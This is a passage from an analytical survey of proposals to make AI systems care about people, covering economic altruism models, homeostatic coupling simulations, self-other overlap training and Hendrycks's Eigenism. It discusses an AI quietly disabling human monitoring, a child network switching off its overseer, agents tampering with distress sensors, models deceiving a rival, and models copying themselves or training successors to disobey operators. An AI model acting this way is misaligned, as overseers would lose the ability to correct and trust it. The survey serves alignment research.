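Bergstrom (1999), in *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, extends the analysis to any number of parties using *dominant-diagonal matrices*. Each matrix is a square table with one row and one column per party. Each row has a 1 in the party's own column and the weights it gives the others in their columns. The diagonal is dominant if the 1 in every row is larger than the sum of the row's other entries, ignoring minus signs. This means that each party's utility would rise by less than one unit if everyone else's rose by one. A table that fails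 this test may pass if the utilities are measured in different units. For example, the table fails if humanity gives the AI's utility a weight of 0.2 and the AI gives humanity's a weight of 4, but dividing the AI's utilities by 4.5 changes the weights to 0.9 and about 0.89, which pass.

In larger groups, each agent must care less about each of the others to avoid the spiral. Two agents that give each other a weight of 0.2 are well clear of it, since the product is 0.04. Among eleven such agents, each gives the other ten a total weight of 2, and the spiral occurs. So if a company ran many copies of an AI that cared about one another, each copy would have to care less about each of the others as the number of copies grew.

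### What the two parties still disagree about

With a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, the divisor 1 − ab is the same for every outcome, so it doesn't affect how either party ranks them. The AI ranks outcomes by m + 0.5h, and humans rank them by h + 0.2m. The AI therefore gives up one unit of its own good only if humans gain more than two, while humans give up one unit of theirs only if the AI gains more than five. Suppose the AI could give up one unit to help people:

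| Human gain | Do humans want it? | Does the AI want it? |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.2 | No | No |
| Between 0.2 and 2 | Yes | No |
| More than 2 | Yes | Yes |

In general, the two disagree whenever the human gain is between a and 1/b. This range narrows as either party cares more about the other, but it closes only when ab = 1, where the utilities stop making sense. So in this model, two parties with well-behaved utilities always disagree about some choices, however much they care about each other.

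The disagreement can extend to survival. In the earlier example, plan A gave humans a 0.9 chance of survival and the AI a 0.5 chance, and plan B gave them 0.6 and 0.8. If h and m are these chances, the AI scores plan A at 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95 and plan B at 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1, so it picks plan B even though it cares about people. Humans score plan A at 1.0 and plan B at 0.76, so they would pick plan A. The AI would agree with them only if b were above 1.

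The AI's ranking doesn't depend on the human weight a. Human affection makes the AI's utility a larger number, but the AI makes the same choices whether people love it or are indifferent to it. Each party is in effect maximising a weighted sum of the kind Harsanyi described, and they disagree because they use different weights. People's protection depends on b, and their care for the AI can help them only by changing what they do.

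A designer could avoid the circle by having the AI value h, the goods humans enjoy, instead of U_H. With two parties this changes none of the AI's choices, but it makes a difference once humans also care about something else. If humans give animal welfare a weight of 0.3, an AI that values human utility at 0.5 also values animal welfare, at 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. An AI that values only h would ignore the animals. Simon and colleagues similarly prefer the circular version because it captures whatever the other person cares about.

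Ray and Vohra prove that when a system like this is well behaved, every equilibrium is Pareto-optimal. An equilibrium is a situation in which no party can do better by changing only its own action. It is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome would make one party better off without making another worse off. The result holds whether the parties love or hate each other, but it requires that each party's actions affect the other only by changing the acting party's own welfare. An AI that takes a town's electricity affects the town directly, so the theorem doesn't cover the conflicts that matter most here.

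Heifetz and colleagues consider two parties who care about each other and divide a fixed stock of one good. Each party's own utility is the logarithm of its share, so every doubling of the share adds the same amount of utility. If humans give the AI's utility a weight of 0.2 and the AI gives humans' utility a weight of 0.5, humans would like to have about 83% of the stock. The AI would like about 67%, leaving humans 33%. If humans have less than 33% or more than 83%, both parties want to move towards the middle. Anywhere in between, one party can gain only if the other loses.

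The AI's willingness to leave people a third depends heavily on the logarithm. If each unit of the good were always worth the same to whoever held it, an AI with b = 0.5 would lose 1 and regain only 0.5 for every unit it left to humans, so it would take everything.

### Becker's rotten kid theorem

In 1974 the economist Gary Becker argued that one caring member can be enough to make a whole family act in its common interest. In his *rotten kid theorem*, the head of a family cares about everyone in it and gives money to each of the others. Every other member, however selfish, then does best by maximising the family's total income. *The Rotten Kid Theorem* (Bergstrom, 2005) sets out a simple version of the proof. The head's gifts determine how much each child ends up with, and every child gets more when the family is richer, so a child who lowers the family's income also ends up with less.

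Suppose the head has an income of 90 and a selfish child has 10, and the head wants the child to have 40% of the total. He gives 30, leaving himself 60 and the child 40. Now the child gets two opportunities before the gift:

- It could gain 5 in a way that costs the head 15. The family total would fall to 90 and the child would end up with 36, so it declines.
- It could give up 5 to bring the head 15. The total would rise to 110 and the child would end up with 44, so it accepts.

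The child has acted as if it cared about the head, although it cares only about its own consumption.

These economists were writing about households, so any application to AI is an inference. If people are the head, even a wholly selfish AI might serve the common good, as long as people cared enough about it to keep giving it the electricity and chips it depends on. If the AI is the head, the theorem explains why selfish people might cooperate with it, but it assumes that the AI already cares enough about people to share with them. The first version is more useful for safety because it does not require the AI to care about people.

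### How the theorem fails

The theorem holds only while the head is still giving. Suppose the child can seize 60 from the head, destroying 10 of it. The head is left with 30 and the child has 60, for a total of 90. The head would like the child to have only 36, but he can't take anything back, so he gives nothing and the child ends up with 60 instead of 40. Economists call this a *corner solution*. Collins, in *Altruists and the knowledge problem*, notes that it arises when the selfish party's gain is large enough to be worth the harm.

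For people to be the head, they would have to stay so much richer than the AI that they would still give it gifts whatever it did, including stealing. This condition could fail before the AI stole anything. If it earned 45 honestly and people earned 55, it would already have more than the 40% they wanted it to have, so they would give it nothing. With no gift to lose, it would take another 5 for itself even though people would lose 15.

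A second requirement is *transferable utility*, meaning that members can pass utility to each other at a fixed rate, as they can with money. Becker illustrated his theorem with a husband who reads at night by a lamp that disturbs his wife's sleep. An electrician offers her a way to disable the lamp without her husband ever learning she was responsible. Becker thought she would refuse even if she were selfish, because her husband would be worse off and give her less. In *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem* (1989), Bergstrom showed that this kind of reasoning can fail.

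For example, suppose the husband divides 100 units of money to maximise the product of his own enjoyment and his wife's. Each unit is worth 1.5 to him and 0.8 to her when the lamp is on, and 1 to each of them when it is off.

| Lamp | Money for each | His enjoyment | Her enjoyment | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | 50 | 75 | 40 | 3,000 |
| Off | 50 | 50 | 50 | 2,500 |

The husband prefers the lamp on, but an equal split of the money is best for him either way, so his wife can disable the lamp, keep the same gift and gain 10. Becker's argument fails here because the lamp changes how much each person gets from a unit of money. Bergstrom found that the theorem generally requires a unit of money to add the same amount to every member's utility, though the members' actions can change that amount if they change it equally for everyone.

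Human oversight of an AI could work like the lamp. Suppose monitoring makes people safer but limits what the AI can do with each chip they give it. A selfish AI might then gain by quietly disabling it, even if people went on supplying chips and never learned who was responsible. This would be ruled out only if monitoring affected the value of resources equally for people and the AI, which seems unlikely. Shutdown decisions look even less promising because they are all-or-nothing. Shelly Lundberg and Robert Pollak found that the theorem can fail dramatically for such choices, as when a family decides whether to move house.

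The order of events also matters, because the head needs the child to act before receiving the gift, as the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out. *Samaritan versus rotten kid* (Dijkstra, 2007) notes that Becker had not discussed the order, and that Hirshleifer made the point by citing *King Lear*, in which a king gives his kingdom to two daughters who then turn on him. In the family above, suppose the child already has its gift of 30 when it gets the chance to gain 5 at a cost of 15 to the head. It takes the chance, and each ends up with 45. A head who foresaw this would have less reason to be generous.

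By analogy, people would have to keep back something the AI still wanted until after its last opportunity to harm them. If the AI will operate indefinitely, it may always have another opportunity, so people could never safely hand over everything. The AI would have little reason to wait for later gifts if it doubted that people would keep giving them, or if it could do better without people.

Giving later also has a drawback, which the economist James Buchanan called the *Samaritan's dilemma*. In Dijkstra's version, someone who expects help works less, because being poorer brings more help. Neil Bruce and Michael Waldman found a similar problem over time. Children who expect gifts later save too little, but if the parents give everything early, the children have no reason to serve the family afterwards. Saving too little is wasteful in a household, but it might be partly welcome in a selfish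 AI, which would go on needing people's reserves if it built up none of its own. However, the AI would also have an incentive to use up what people gave it and come back for more.

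## Simulated agents that feel a partner's distress

In Becker's model, the head of the family gets a selfish child to behave well by controlling what the child will receive. A designer could instead leave an agent selfish but make a partner's hunger disturb the agent's own internal state. Researchers have built small simulated agents that work this way and have tried a related idea on language models.

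The simulated agents are *homeostatic*, meaning that each acts to keep an internal quantity, such as energy, near a set level, much as a body keeps its temperature near 37°C. The agent's *drive* measures how far it is from that level. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward, and a homeostatic agent's reward is the fall in its drive:

reward = β × (drive before − drive after)

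Here β is a positive constant. Suppose β is 100 and the drive is the square of the agent's energy shortfall. A meal that cuts the shortfall from 0.5 to 0.4 lowers the drive from 0.25 to 0.16 and earns a reward of 9. The same meal earns only 1 if it cuts the shortfall from 0.1 to 0. An agent at its set level gains nothing from more food.

### Seeing a partner's hunger and sharing it

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) put pairs of such agents in three environments. They based the simplest on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. One agent, the possessor, has all the food and at each step either eats or passes food to its partner, which cannot act. Each agent's energy is either high or low. High energy has a 10% chance of becoming low at each step, and food restores it. An episode ends after 2,000 steps, or sooner if either agent's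 energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

Yoshida and Man trained four versions of the possessor, 20 times each:

| Version | Sees the partner's energy | Partner's drive enters its own |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Cognitive | Yes | No |
| Affective | No | Yes |
| Full | Yes | Yes |

In the affective and full versions, the possessor's drive was its own drive plus 0.5 times its partner's. Only these two versions learned to share, and they kept both agents alive for long episodes. The cognitive possessor could see its partner's hunger but didn't pass food. The affective possessor couldn't see when its partner was hungry, so it passed food very often, while the full possessor passed food mainly when its partner was hungry.

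A weight of 0.5 was enough because passing food usually raised the possessor's own drive only a little. Low energy adds about 2.9 to an agent's drive. If the possessor's energy is high and its partner's is low, passing food lowers the coupled drive by half of 2.9, or about 1.5. Passing also gives the possessor a 10% chance of becoming low itself, which adds about 0.3 to its drive on average. If both are low, eating lowers the coupled drive by 2.9 and passing lowers it by 1.5, so on the next step alone the possessor does better to feed itself first.

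In the second environment, the possessor had to fetch food from one end of a five-position track and carry it to a partner trapped at the other end. In the third, both agents moved around a field, and each occasionally had an accident that left it unable to move until the other brought food. Again, only coupled agents learned to help.

Yoshida and Man also ended the episode for both agents as soon as either one failed. A possessor that let its partner starve cut short its own run, yet without coupling it never learned to feed the partner, probably because its reward came from reducing its drive and not from staying in operation. An agent close to its set level earns almost nothing per step, so it loses almost nothing if the episode ends early and, unlike Omohundro's chess robot, has little reason to stay on. Tying two agents' survival together gives an agent a reason to help only if it values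 its own survival.

Needing the partner's help didn't work either. In the field, each agent would eventually need the other to rescue it, but each had an accident only about once in 2,000 steps. The agents discounted the future by 1% per step, so a benefit 1,000 steps away was worth less than a ten-thousandth as much as an immediate one. The prospect of needing rescue therefore gave them almost no reason to keep their partner alive.

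So far the simulation had given the possessor its partner's true energy level. Real agents have to work from outward signs, so Yoshida and Man gave each agent an "expression", a list of five numbers that a fixed formula computed from its internal state. The possessor learned to work backwards from its own expressions to its own energy, then applied the same decoder to its partner's expressions. They measured how many steps both agents lasted on the track:

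| Decoder | Cognitive | Affective | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 342–356 | 2,147 | 2,625–2,812 |
| Untrained | 295–368 | 1,628 | 1,125–1,182 |

The ranges cover two set-ups, one where the possessor saw the raw expression and one where it saw the decoded energy. A partner that started at its set level and never ate would last about 333 steps, so the cognitive possessors did no better than possessors that never helped. Training the decoder more than doubled survival in the full version. Yoshida and Man were surprised that even an untrained decoder, which turned expressions into more or less arbitrary numbers, produced some helping on the track. It produced none in the simpler food-sharing environment.

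### The point at which an agent gives up its food

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the contrast in a smaller agent that doesn't learn, so that every step of its decisions is open to inspection. Its distress depends on two shortfalls:

d_self = max(0, set level − own energy)

d_other = max(0, set level − partner's energy)

d = d_self + λ × d_other

The *coupling strength*, λ, is the weight given to the partner's distress in the agent's own state. It works much like the weight b in the equations for mutual care, but in only one direction, so distress can't pass back and forth. The agent predicts its own internal state under each available plan and picks the plan with the best score. The score has no term for the partner's welfare, so the partner affects the agent's choice only because its distress raises d.

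In the first task, the agent has one item of food and energy of 0.55, and its partner has energy of 0.20. The agent eats the food if λ is below about 0.91 and passes it to its partner if λ is higher. With no coupling, eating scores 0.400 higher than passing. At λ = 0.95, passing scores 0.077 higher. An agent that could see its partner's energy but had no coupling behaved exactly like one that could not see it.

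The second task takes place in a corridor with food at the left end, the partner at the right end and a hazard in the middle. The agent has 18 steps and plans ten steps ahead. Without coupling, it fetches the food, eats it and then idles while its partner runs down. With coupling, it carries the food across and hands it over at step 9. Helping cost the agent energy in both tasks:

| Task | What the agent does | Its final energy | Partner's final energy |
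|---|---|---|---|
| One item of food | Eats it | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| One item of food | Passes it | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Corridor | Eats the food | 0.745 | 0.02 |
| Corridor | Delivers the food | 0.605 | 0.27 |

In the first task, the partner gains exactly what the agent gives up, 0.25. This probably explains why the agent passes the food only when the partner's distress counts almost as much as its own. In the corridor, the agent gives up only 0.14 and the partner still gains 0.25. Sanyal counts any rise above the partner's starting energy as a rescue, so a rescued partner could still be well below its set level.

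To check that coupling caused the helping, Sanyal damaged the agent in two ways, which he calls lesions. One switched the coupling off, and the other kept it on but fed it the wrong energy reading for the partner. Either lesion stopped the helping completely in both tasks, while a sham lesion that changed nothing left it intact.

Sanyal then varied λ from 0 to 1 in the corridor under three levels of load, which set how fast the agents burned energy and how much they got from food. Under low load, the agent helped at every tested λ from 0.25 upwards, although the harm to itself rose sharply at λ = 1. Under medium and high load, the agent never managed an effective handover or rescued its partner, even when the partner's distress counted as much as its own. Coupling can motivate an agent to help, but the agent also needs enough energy and time to do so.

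The finding that observing a partner's distress does not by itself lead an agent to help is weaker than it sounds. As Sanyal points out, setting λ to 0 removes the only way the partner could affect the agent's score, so the agent could not have helped for the partner's sake. In a more complex simulated world, an uncoupled agent that could see its partner's hunger might feed the partner because it needed the partner's work.

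### From a toy partner to humanity

In these toy worlds, the agent controls all the food, and in most of them its partner has nothing to offer in return. This is an important similarity to the situation people fear with advanced AI. Coupled agents help their partners anyway, so a coupled AI in the earlier data centre example would still have a reason to supply the town after robots had taken over the technicians' work.

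A coupled agent still doesn't quite care about its partner, because it acts to lower its own distress, and helping is only one way to do that. Since λ × d_other is never negative, setting λ to 0 can't raise the agent's distress and will lower it whenever the partner is distressed. If Sanyal's planner had an action that cut the coupling, and could predict its effect, it would have a reason to take that action and then eat the food. An agent that valued its partner's welfare as an end in itself would reject the cut, because the partner would starve. Omohundro's argument that agents protect their goals therefore suggests that an agent would preserve this kind of care, but it may not extend to a coupling that only adds to the agent's distress.

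Neither Sanyal nor Yoshida and Man gave their agents this option. Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, tested something close to it. In his simulation, a "mother" network trains a "child" network to bring water to thirsty people, although the child earns reward from a task of its own. If the child tries to neglect someone, the mother stops it from earning further reward. When Balogh let the child switch the mother off, the child earned more reward by doing so whenever the reward for bringing water was less than about 0.82 times the reward for its own task. At a ratio of 0.5, the child frequently switched the mother off in all five runs. Hinton has argued that an AI that cares will not want to stop caring even if it can. Balogh has no general result on whether the child would choose to keep caring.

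Even without tampering, a large enough gain can outweigh a fixed amount of concern for others, and Balogh calculates how large. If bringing water is worth 3 and neglecting someone has a penalty of 1,000, the child will neglect them as soon as its own task is worth more than 1,003. A fixed penalty is safe only if the agent's own rewards have a limit. When every action is worth between −M and M to the agent, a penalty above 2M always outweighs the gain from neglect. Homeostatic agents have an advantage because their needs can be met. An AI that wanted only enough electricity to run would gain little by taking a town's supply once it had enough. An AI that always wanted more computing power would lack this limit, however strongly a designer coupled it to people.

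Balogh's own solution is a veto that removes harmful actions before the child compares rewards. The veto works no matter how large the rewards become, but only if the child correctly predicts the consequences of its actions and cannot tamper with the veto.

A coupled agent also responds to a reading of distress, which can differ from the actual distress. Sanyal's wrong-reading lesion shows that a bad signal can be as damaging as no coupling. An AI coupled to human distress could lower the reading by helping people, but also by sedating them or interfering with the sensors. Balogh calculated how much false reassurance it takes for a learned judgement to permit harm. His child network scores actions from 0 to 1 and permits those that score at least 0.5. Neglecting a thirsty person should score 0.2. If a second source always reports a perfect 1 and has 37.5% of the weight in training, the score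 becomes 0.625 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 1 = 0.5, and the network permits neglect. Poisoning someone should score 0, so the network permits it only if the false source has at least half the weight. Networks that Balogh trained matched these thresholds to within 0.003.

A coupled agent can be exploited even when its signal is accurate. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026) had simulated agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Selfish agents never settled into cooperation, even when they could model their opponents. Agents that weighted the other's payoff 1.5 times as heavily as their own cooperated with each other in 95% of rounds. But they also kept cooperating with a selfish agent that defected,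 and earned 4.99 less per round than it did. An AI that kept yielding to a selfish person or a rival AI in this way might soon have little left to protect anyone else with.

The partners in these experiments also have needs that the agent can easily understand. Yoshida and Man's decoder works because both agents turn energy into expressions by the same formula. An AI that learned what distress looks like from its own states would have no such guide to human grief or loss of freedom. Kuhn, Pang and Chauhan (2026), in *Artificial Empathy*, took a small step towards understanding a partner with different goals. They took an agent that had learned to collect food and had it watch a second agent heading for the edge of a grid, alongside a decoy that moved at random. The resulting system learned to imitate the second agent and performed nearly as well. It has not yet acted on anyone's behalf, and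 it was tested in a small grid that it could see in full, using a food-collecting agent that Kuhn and colleagues had picked for its similar structure.

An AI coupled to humanity would also have eight billion partners instead of one. If a designer coupled it to their average distress, one person's starvation would barely change the average. If the designer used the total instead, human distress might far outweigh the AI's own needs, and the AI could deplete itself while relieving only a fraction of that distress.

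### Self-other overlap in language models

Language models have no energy level to couple to a partner's, but they do have internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text. In *Self-Other Overlap* (2024), AE Studio, a software consultancy with an alignment research team, proposed training models so that these activations are similar when a model reasons about itself and about others. The method is inspired by neuroscience. People who perform extreme acts of altruism show more overlap than others between their brain responses to their own distress and to someone else's, and people with psychopathic traits show less.

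In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tested self-other overlap on a story about a burglary. The model plays a burglar who wants to steal an expensive object and knows which room it is in. Bob, a rival burglar, asks where it is. The researchers counted the model's answer as deceptive if it sent Bob to the room with a cheap object.

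The training used pairs of prompts that differed only in whom they were about. In one, the model plans to steal the object and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob plans to steal it and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. The training adjusted the model to shrink the difference between its activations on the two prompts at one layer. A model advising itself would presumably name the room with the expensive object, so the training pushes it towards naming that room to Bob too.

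| Model | Deceptive answers before | With a request to be honest | After overlap training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6% | 73.2% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 100% | 9.4% |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100% | 100% | 2.7% |

Scores on a general test of ability stayed level for Mistral and fell by about 5% for the two larger models. The effect carried over to some other stories. In a treasure-hunt story, deception fell from about 100% to zero in the larger models but stayed at 99.7% in Mistral. In a story about escaping a locked room, Mistral still deceived 59% of the time.

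These effects are large, but they are evidence about honesty in short stories, and a model can be honest with Bob without caring what happens to him. Carauleanu and colleagues compared their method with asking the model to be honest, not with ordinary training on honest answers, so it isn't clear that the overlap itself matters. In Gemma, their original measure of overlap across the model did not change, even though deception fell by 90 percentage points. They found an increase only in a different set of layers.

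Their second experiment raises a further doubt. One simulated agent knew where a goal was, and a second agent followed the first. Carauleanu and colleagues rewarded the first agent for luring the second to a false goal. Overlap training made the first agent behave much more like an honest one, even with that reward still in place. The amount of overlap also distinguished honest agents from deceptive ones perfectly, given at least 500 episodes. But they measured overlap by comparing the first agent's activations when the second was in view with its activations when the second was out of sight. The honest agent had no reason to pay attention to its follower, so its activations would change less. An agent completely indifferent to others would therefore show high overlap on this measure.

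Critics worry that if the method works too well, an AI could confuse the user's wishes with its own, so that when asked for a sandwich it makes one for itself. Carauleanu and colleagues answer that training can include a term that preserves ability, and that their models could still mostly tell their own beliefs from Bob's. Two models scored 100% on a test of this, and the third scored 95%. But the test didn't cover keeping track of whose wishes to serve, which is harder than keeping track of who believes what. Critics also argue that a capable AI would know that it is not the person it is talking to, and might deliberately undo the training once it could reflect on its goals. Ordinary training could also undo it, by correcting the mistakes a model makes when it confuses itself with others.

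No independent team appears to have published a replication, though AE Studio says its own work on overlap is continuing. Kuhn and colleagues call the method "primarily intuition-driven" and note that it relies on finding where a model represents itself and others. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) has since begun to examine this with a test that gives a model the same text as its own message, as a user's message and as a system instruction, and checks whether the model's activations distinguish its own message from the others. Carauleanu and colleagues had suggested using the assistant and user roles as "self" and "other" in future training. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) more directly identifies internal features associated with altruistic choices and shows that changing them changes what the model chooses. If that approach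 extends beyond simple choices, designers could try to strengthen a model's concern for others without weakening its distinction between itself and the people it serves.

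## Hendrycks's Eigenism: human welfare as part of the AI's own interest

Self-other overlap training pushes a model to process itself and other people in similar ways. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, makes the bolder claim that the boundary between self and other is a matter of degree. In June 2026 he proposed Eigenism, an ethical theory in which part of an AI's identity can lie in another being. If part of it lies in a person, that person's welfare is partly the AI's own. No other proposal combines human and AI welfare in one formula so explicitly.

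### The formula

An AI can run as several copies, pause, or merge with another system, so Hendrycks argues that it has no reason to identify with any one piece of hardware. What it has reason to care about is a pattern of information, made up of its memories, values and ways of thinking. An agent with pattern u ranks outcomes by

S = Σ c_u(i) × w(i)

The sum runs over every being i, including the agent. Here w(i) is how well being i fares, and c_u(i) is its *connectedness*, a number from 0 to 1 giving the share of the agent's pattern that it carries.

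Older theories fit the same formula. An egoist gives itself a connectedness of 1 and everyone else 0, and a utilitarian gives every being the same value. Hendrycks prefers a measure in between, which gives no weight to a being that carries none of the pattern. Weight falls as information is lost over time, so distant descendants count for less without a separate discount rate. Beings that carry the same information split the weight for it, so the shares of everyone now alive add up to 1.

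Hendrycks measures overlap by *mutual information*, the number of bits you can learn about one thing from another. If an AI and a person both remember the answers to the same ten yes-or-no questions, and each answer was equally likely to be yes or no, they have ten bits in common. Crediting each of them with all ten would count the same bits twice. Hendrycks avoids this with the Shapley value, which adds the carriers one at a time, credits each with the bits it contributes, and averages the results over every possible order. The AI contributes ten bits if it is added first and none if it is added second, and the same is true of the person, so each gets credit for five.

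When the pattern divides into separate pieces, and each carrier holds a piece either completely or not at all, the calculation reduces to

c_u(i) = (1 / total bits) × Σ (bits in the piece / number of carriers)

where the sum covers only the pieces that i carries. Counting bits has an odd side effect, because random noise contains a lot of information in this sense. An AI with scrambled weights could appear to have a very rich identity. Hendrycks suggests replacing ordinary information with *effective complexity*, which counts only organised structure.

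### An AI and one person

Suppose an AI's pattern has 100 bits. Of these, 60 are generic knowledge that millions of others carry, 30 belong to the AI alone, and 10 are private history it shares with one person.

| Piece | Bits | Carriers | Credit to the AI | Credit to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic knowledge | 60 | Millions | About 0 | About 0 |
| The AI's own | 30 | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Private history | 10 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
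| Total | 100 | | About 35 | About 5 |

The AI's connectedness is about 0.35 to itself and 0.05 to the person. Giving up one unit of its own wellbeing lowers its utility by 0.35, and each unit the person gains raises it by 0.05, so the AI makes the sacrifice only if the person gains more than seven units. This corresponds to a weight b of one seventh in the model of mutual care. The AI would also accept a loss to the person of almost seven units in order to gain one unit itself.

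If a third being also stores the private history, each carrier gets a third of the ten bits, and the person's share falls from 0.05 to about 0.033. The AI's own share falls only slightly, to about 0.333. The person must now gain more than ten units to justify the AI's sacrifice of one, even though the person has not changed and needs help no less than before.

### Identity engineering

Hendrycks expects control of AI to become less reliable as the gap in ability between AI and people grows. An AI that obeys only because it can't escape will have no reason to obey once it can. He recommends *identity engineering*, giving an AI a long history with a particular person so that the person becomes a large part of its pattern. The pair would have private conversations, solve problems together and build projects that exist nowhere else. His model is the bond between a parent and an infant, who is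 weaker but greatly influences the parent without using force.

On this view, personalisation contributes to safety. A model that serves hundreds of millions of people in the same way shares almost nothing with one user that it doesn't also share with the rest, so each user has a weight near zero. Privacy contributes to safety for the same reason. If a company trained its general model on everyone's private conversations, a history carried only by one user and their AI could gain millions of other carriers. But privacy can also reduce safety, since a developer that can't see the conversations will find it harder to notice a companion AI deceiving its user or helping that user harm others.

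The tie could also weaken as the AI learns. Suppose the AI in the example gains 900 bits of knowledge that nobody else has. The pattern now has 1,000 bits, so the AI's share is (30 + 900 + 5) / 1,000 = 0.935 and the person's share is 5 / 1,000 = 0.005. The person must now gain 187 units, up from seven, before the AI gives up one. The ratio would stay at seven only if the shared history grew in proportion to what the AI learns alone. But a person can add to that history only at human speed, while the AI could be working on thousands of other things.

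Hendrycks gives three further reasons to expect the arrangement to last. First, different AIs would be attached to different people, so an attack on humanity would threaten part of many AIs' identities, and those AIs would unite against it. Second, an AI that abandoned people once they became useless would get a reputation for abandoning partners, and other AIs would trust it less. Third, every powerful AI will one day be obsolete and may depend on its successors to keep it running or restore it from an archive, so it has a reason to uphold a norm of looking after predecessors, including humans.

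To support that norm, Hendrycks imagines future communities deciding whom to restore, and with how much computing power, based on how each being had behaved. He thinks the threat of exclusion would be credible because the communities would have to ration resources anyway, and refusing to restore a destructive agent would free some up. They would also offer agents with a bad record a way to recover their standing, so that no agent would feel it had nothing left to lose.

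Only the first of these reasons comes from the AI's care for people. Reputation matters because the AI depends on other AIs, and the hope of restoration matters because it depends on future communities. Neither reason would hold for an AI that had no serious rivals and expected to stay in power. Even among many AIs, one that broke faith with humans might not lose much trust if the others regarded humans as a special case. Hendrycks doesn't rely on attachment alone, since he would withhold significant autonomy from AIs until they had roles and lasting relationships in human society.

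### From one person to humanity

An AI attached to one person could protect that person while doing great harm to everyone else. If many AIs had human companions, they might fight over whose companions to protect, or agree to spare one another's companions and neglect people who had none. Attachments to particular people protect humanity only if they cover nearly everyone or if the AIs also give weight to strangers' welfare.

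Hendrycks's estimates for a typical human suggest that this weight could be small. He calls the figures illustrative, and they depend on guesses about how much experience people share and how fast they forget it.

| Being | Connectedness of each | Connectedness of the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Self | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| Spouse | 0.093 | 0.093 |
| Only child | 0.085 | 0.085 |
| Close AI companion, if sentient | 0.070 | 0.070 |
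| Best friend | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Family dog | 0.0038 | 0.0038 |
| Strangers from the same culture (300 million) | 7.5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.0022 |
| Foreign strangers (7.8 billion) | 6.3 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0049 |

Hendrycks stresses that strangers matter more collectively, so it can be rational to accept an inconvenient policy that greatly helps millions of people. But all strangers together still have a weight of only about 0.007. If each lost a unit of wellbeing, an agent with these weights would need to gain only about 0.012 units (0.007 / 0.577) to offset the loss. He adds that people also have reasons to uphold norms against cruelty, because they benefit from living under them. An AI that didn't need human society would lack many of those reasons.

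An AI's weights could be different, because so much of what it knows comes from human writing. Let the 60 generic bits in the example be language and common knowledge that all eight billion people carry. Humanity's weight then depends on how many AI instances carry the same knowledge:

| Carriers of the generic knowledge | Humanity's share of it | Gain to the AI that outweighs one unit lost by every person |
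|---|---|---|
| 8 billion people | 0.60 | 1.9 |
| 8 billion people and 8 billion AI instances | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| 8 billion people and 792 billion AI instances | 0.006 | 0.16 |

(The last column includes the 0.05 for the person the AI knows.) Each additional AI instance reduces humanity's weight. Even in the top row, a loss of one unit by each of eight billion people counts for no more than a gain of about two units by one AI. The shares must add up to 1, so a large population doesn't get more weight for its size.

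Hendrycks extends the theory to whole communities by changing whose pattern counts. A mayor should use the city's pattern, including its laws, memories and mutual trust, instead of the mayor's own. In his example, the mayor of Chicago should refuse to sell the city's parks to buy a computer for a "utility monster", because the machine is not part of the city's life. An AI that used humanity's pattern would give strangers much more weight. But it wouldn't learn to do that from a private history with one user, so its designers would need another way to make it act in the community's interest.

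### Why a trained AI would adopt the formula

Hendrycks argues that the formula describes rational self-interest once an agent sees how far its self extends. This assumes that the AI is already self-interested and already accepts that it is a pattern. An AI whose utility function counted only paperclips could accept this account of identity and still care only about paperclips. It would also have a reason to resist having its goal replaced with S, by Omohundro's argument that agents protect their utility functions. A developer would therefore have to train the AI to use the formula. If training can do that, it might be able to teach the AI to value people directly, rather than as part of itself.

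*Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, a post on Bentham's Substack, argues that Eigenism would collapse into egoism if each of us turned out to be an indivisible soul. A language model could draw a similarly narrow boundary around itself. There is some evidence that developers can change what a model identifies with. When Hao and Ho trained models to identify with their running process, those models never accepted an identical deployment as themselves. Models trained to identify with their weights, goal or preferences did so in 70% to 83% of responses. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) cites separate work by Douglas and colleagues, who found that how a prompt frames an AI's identity can influence its behaviour.

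But none of the selves Hao and Ho trained models to identify with included a human. Their other results are also worrying for identity engineering. Untrained models approved a proposal to copy their own deployment 15% of the time, even though the copy would bring no practical benefit. Models that identified with something copyable approved it 42% to 53% of the time. Hao and Ho also asked models to configure a more capable successor on an operator's behalf. Untrained models told the successor to follow the operator 96% of the time. Models that identified with their family of models, their goal or their preferences did so only 41% to 46% of the time, and they trained the successor as their own continuation about as often.

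The training was light and used a single random seed, but these stated choices suggest that teaching a model what it is can have effects that nobody put in the training data. When the models could choose a successor's training data, they favoured their own idea of the self in 67% to 88% of responses. This might help Hendrycks's proposal, since an AI whose idea of itself included people might pass that idea on.

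### Adding trillions of AIs

Hendrycks uses the Shapley share to explain why a vast population of AIs would not justify replacing humanity. An appendix sets out the argument using the example of a community of N people with pattern u, all with high wellbeing, and a proposal to add M newcomers whose lives are barely worth living.

1. The newcomers have no special history with the community. They carry only its generic part, such as language and common knowledge, which makes up a fraction g of the pattern.
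2. The N members already carry this part, so N + M carriers now split it. Each newcomer's connectedness is g / (N + M).
3. Together the newcomers contribute g × M / (N + M) × w_low. However large M becomes, this never exceeds g × w_low.
4. The newcomers take their share from the members. The net change is therefore g × M / (N + M) × (w_low − w_high), which is negative.

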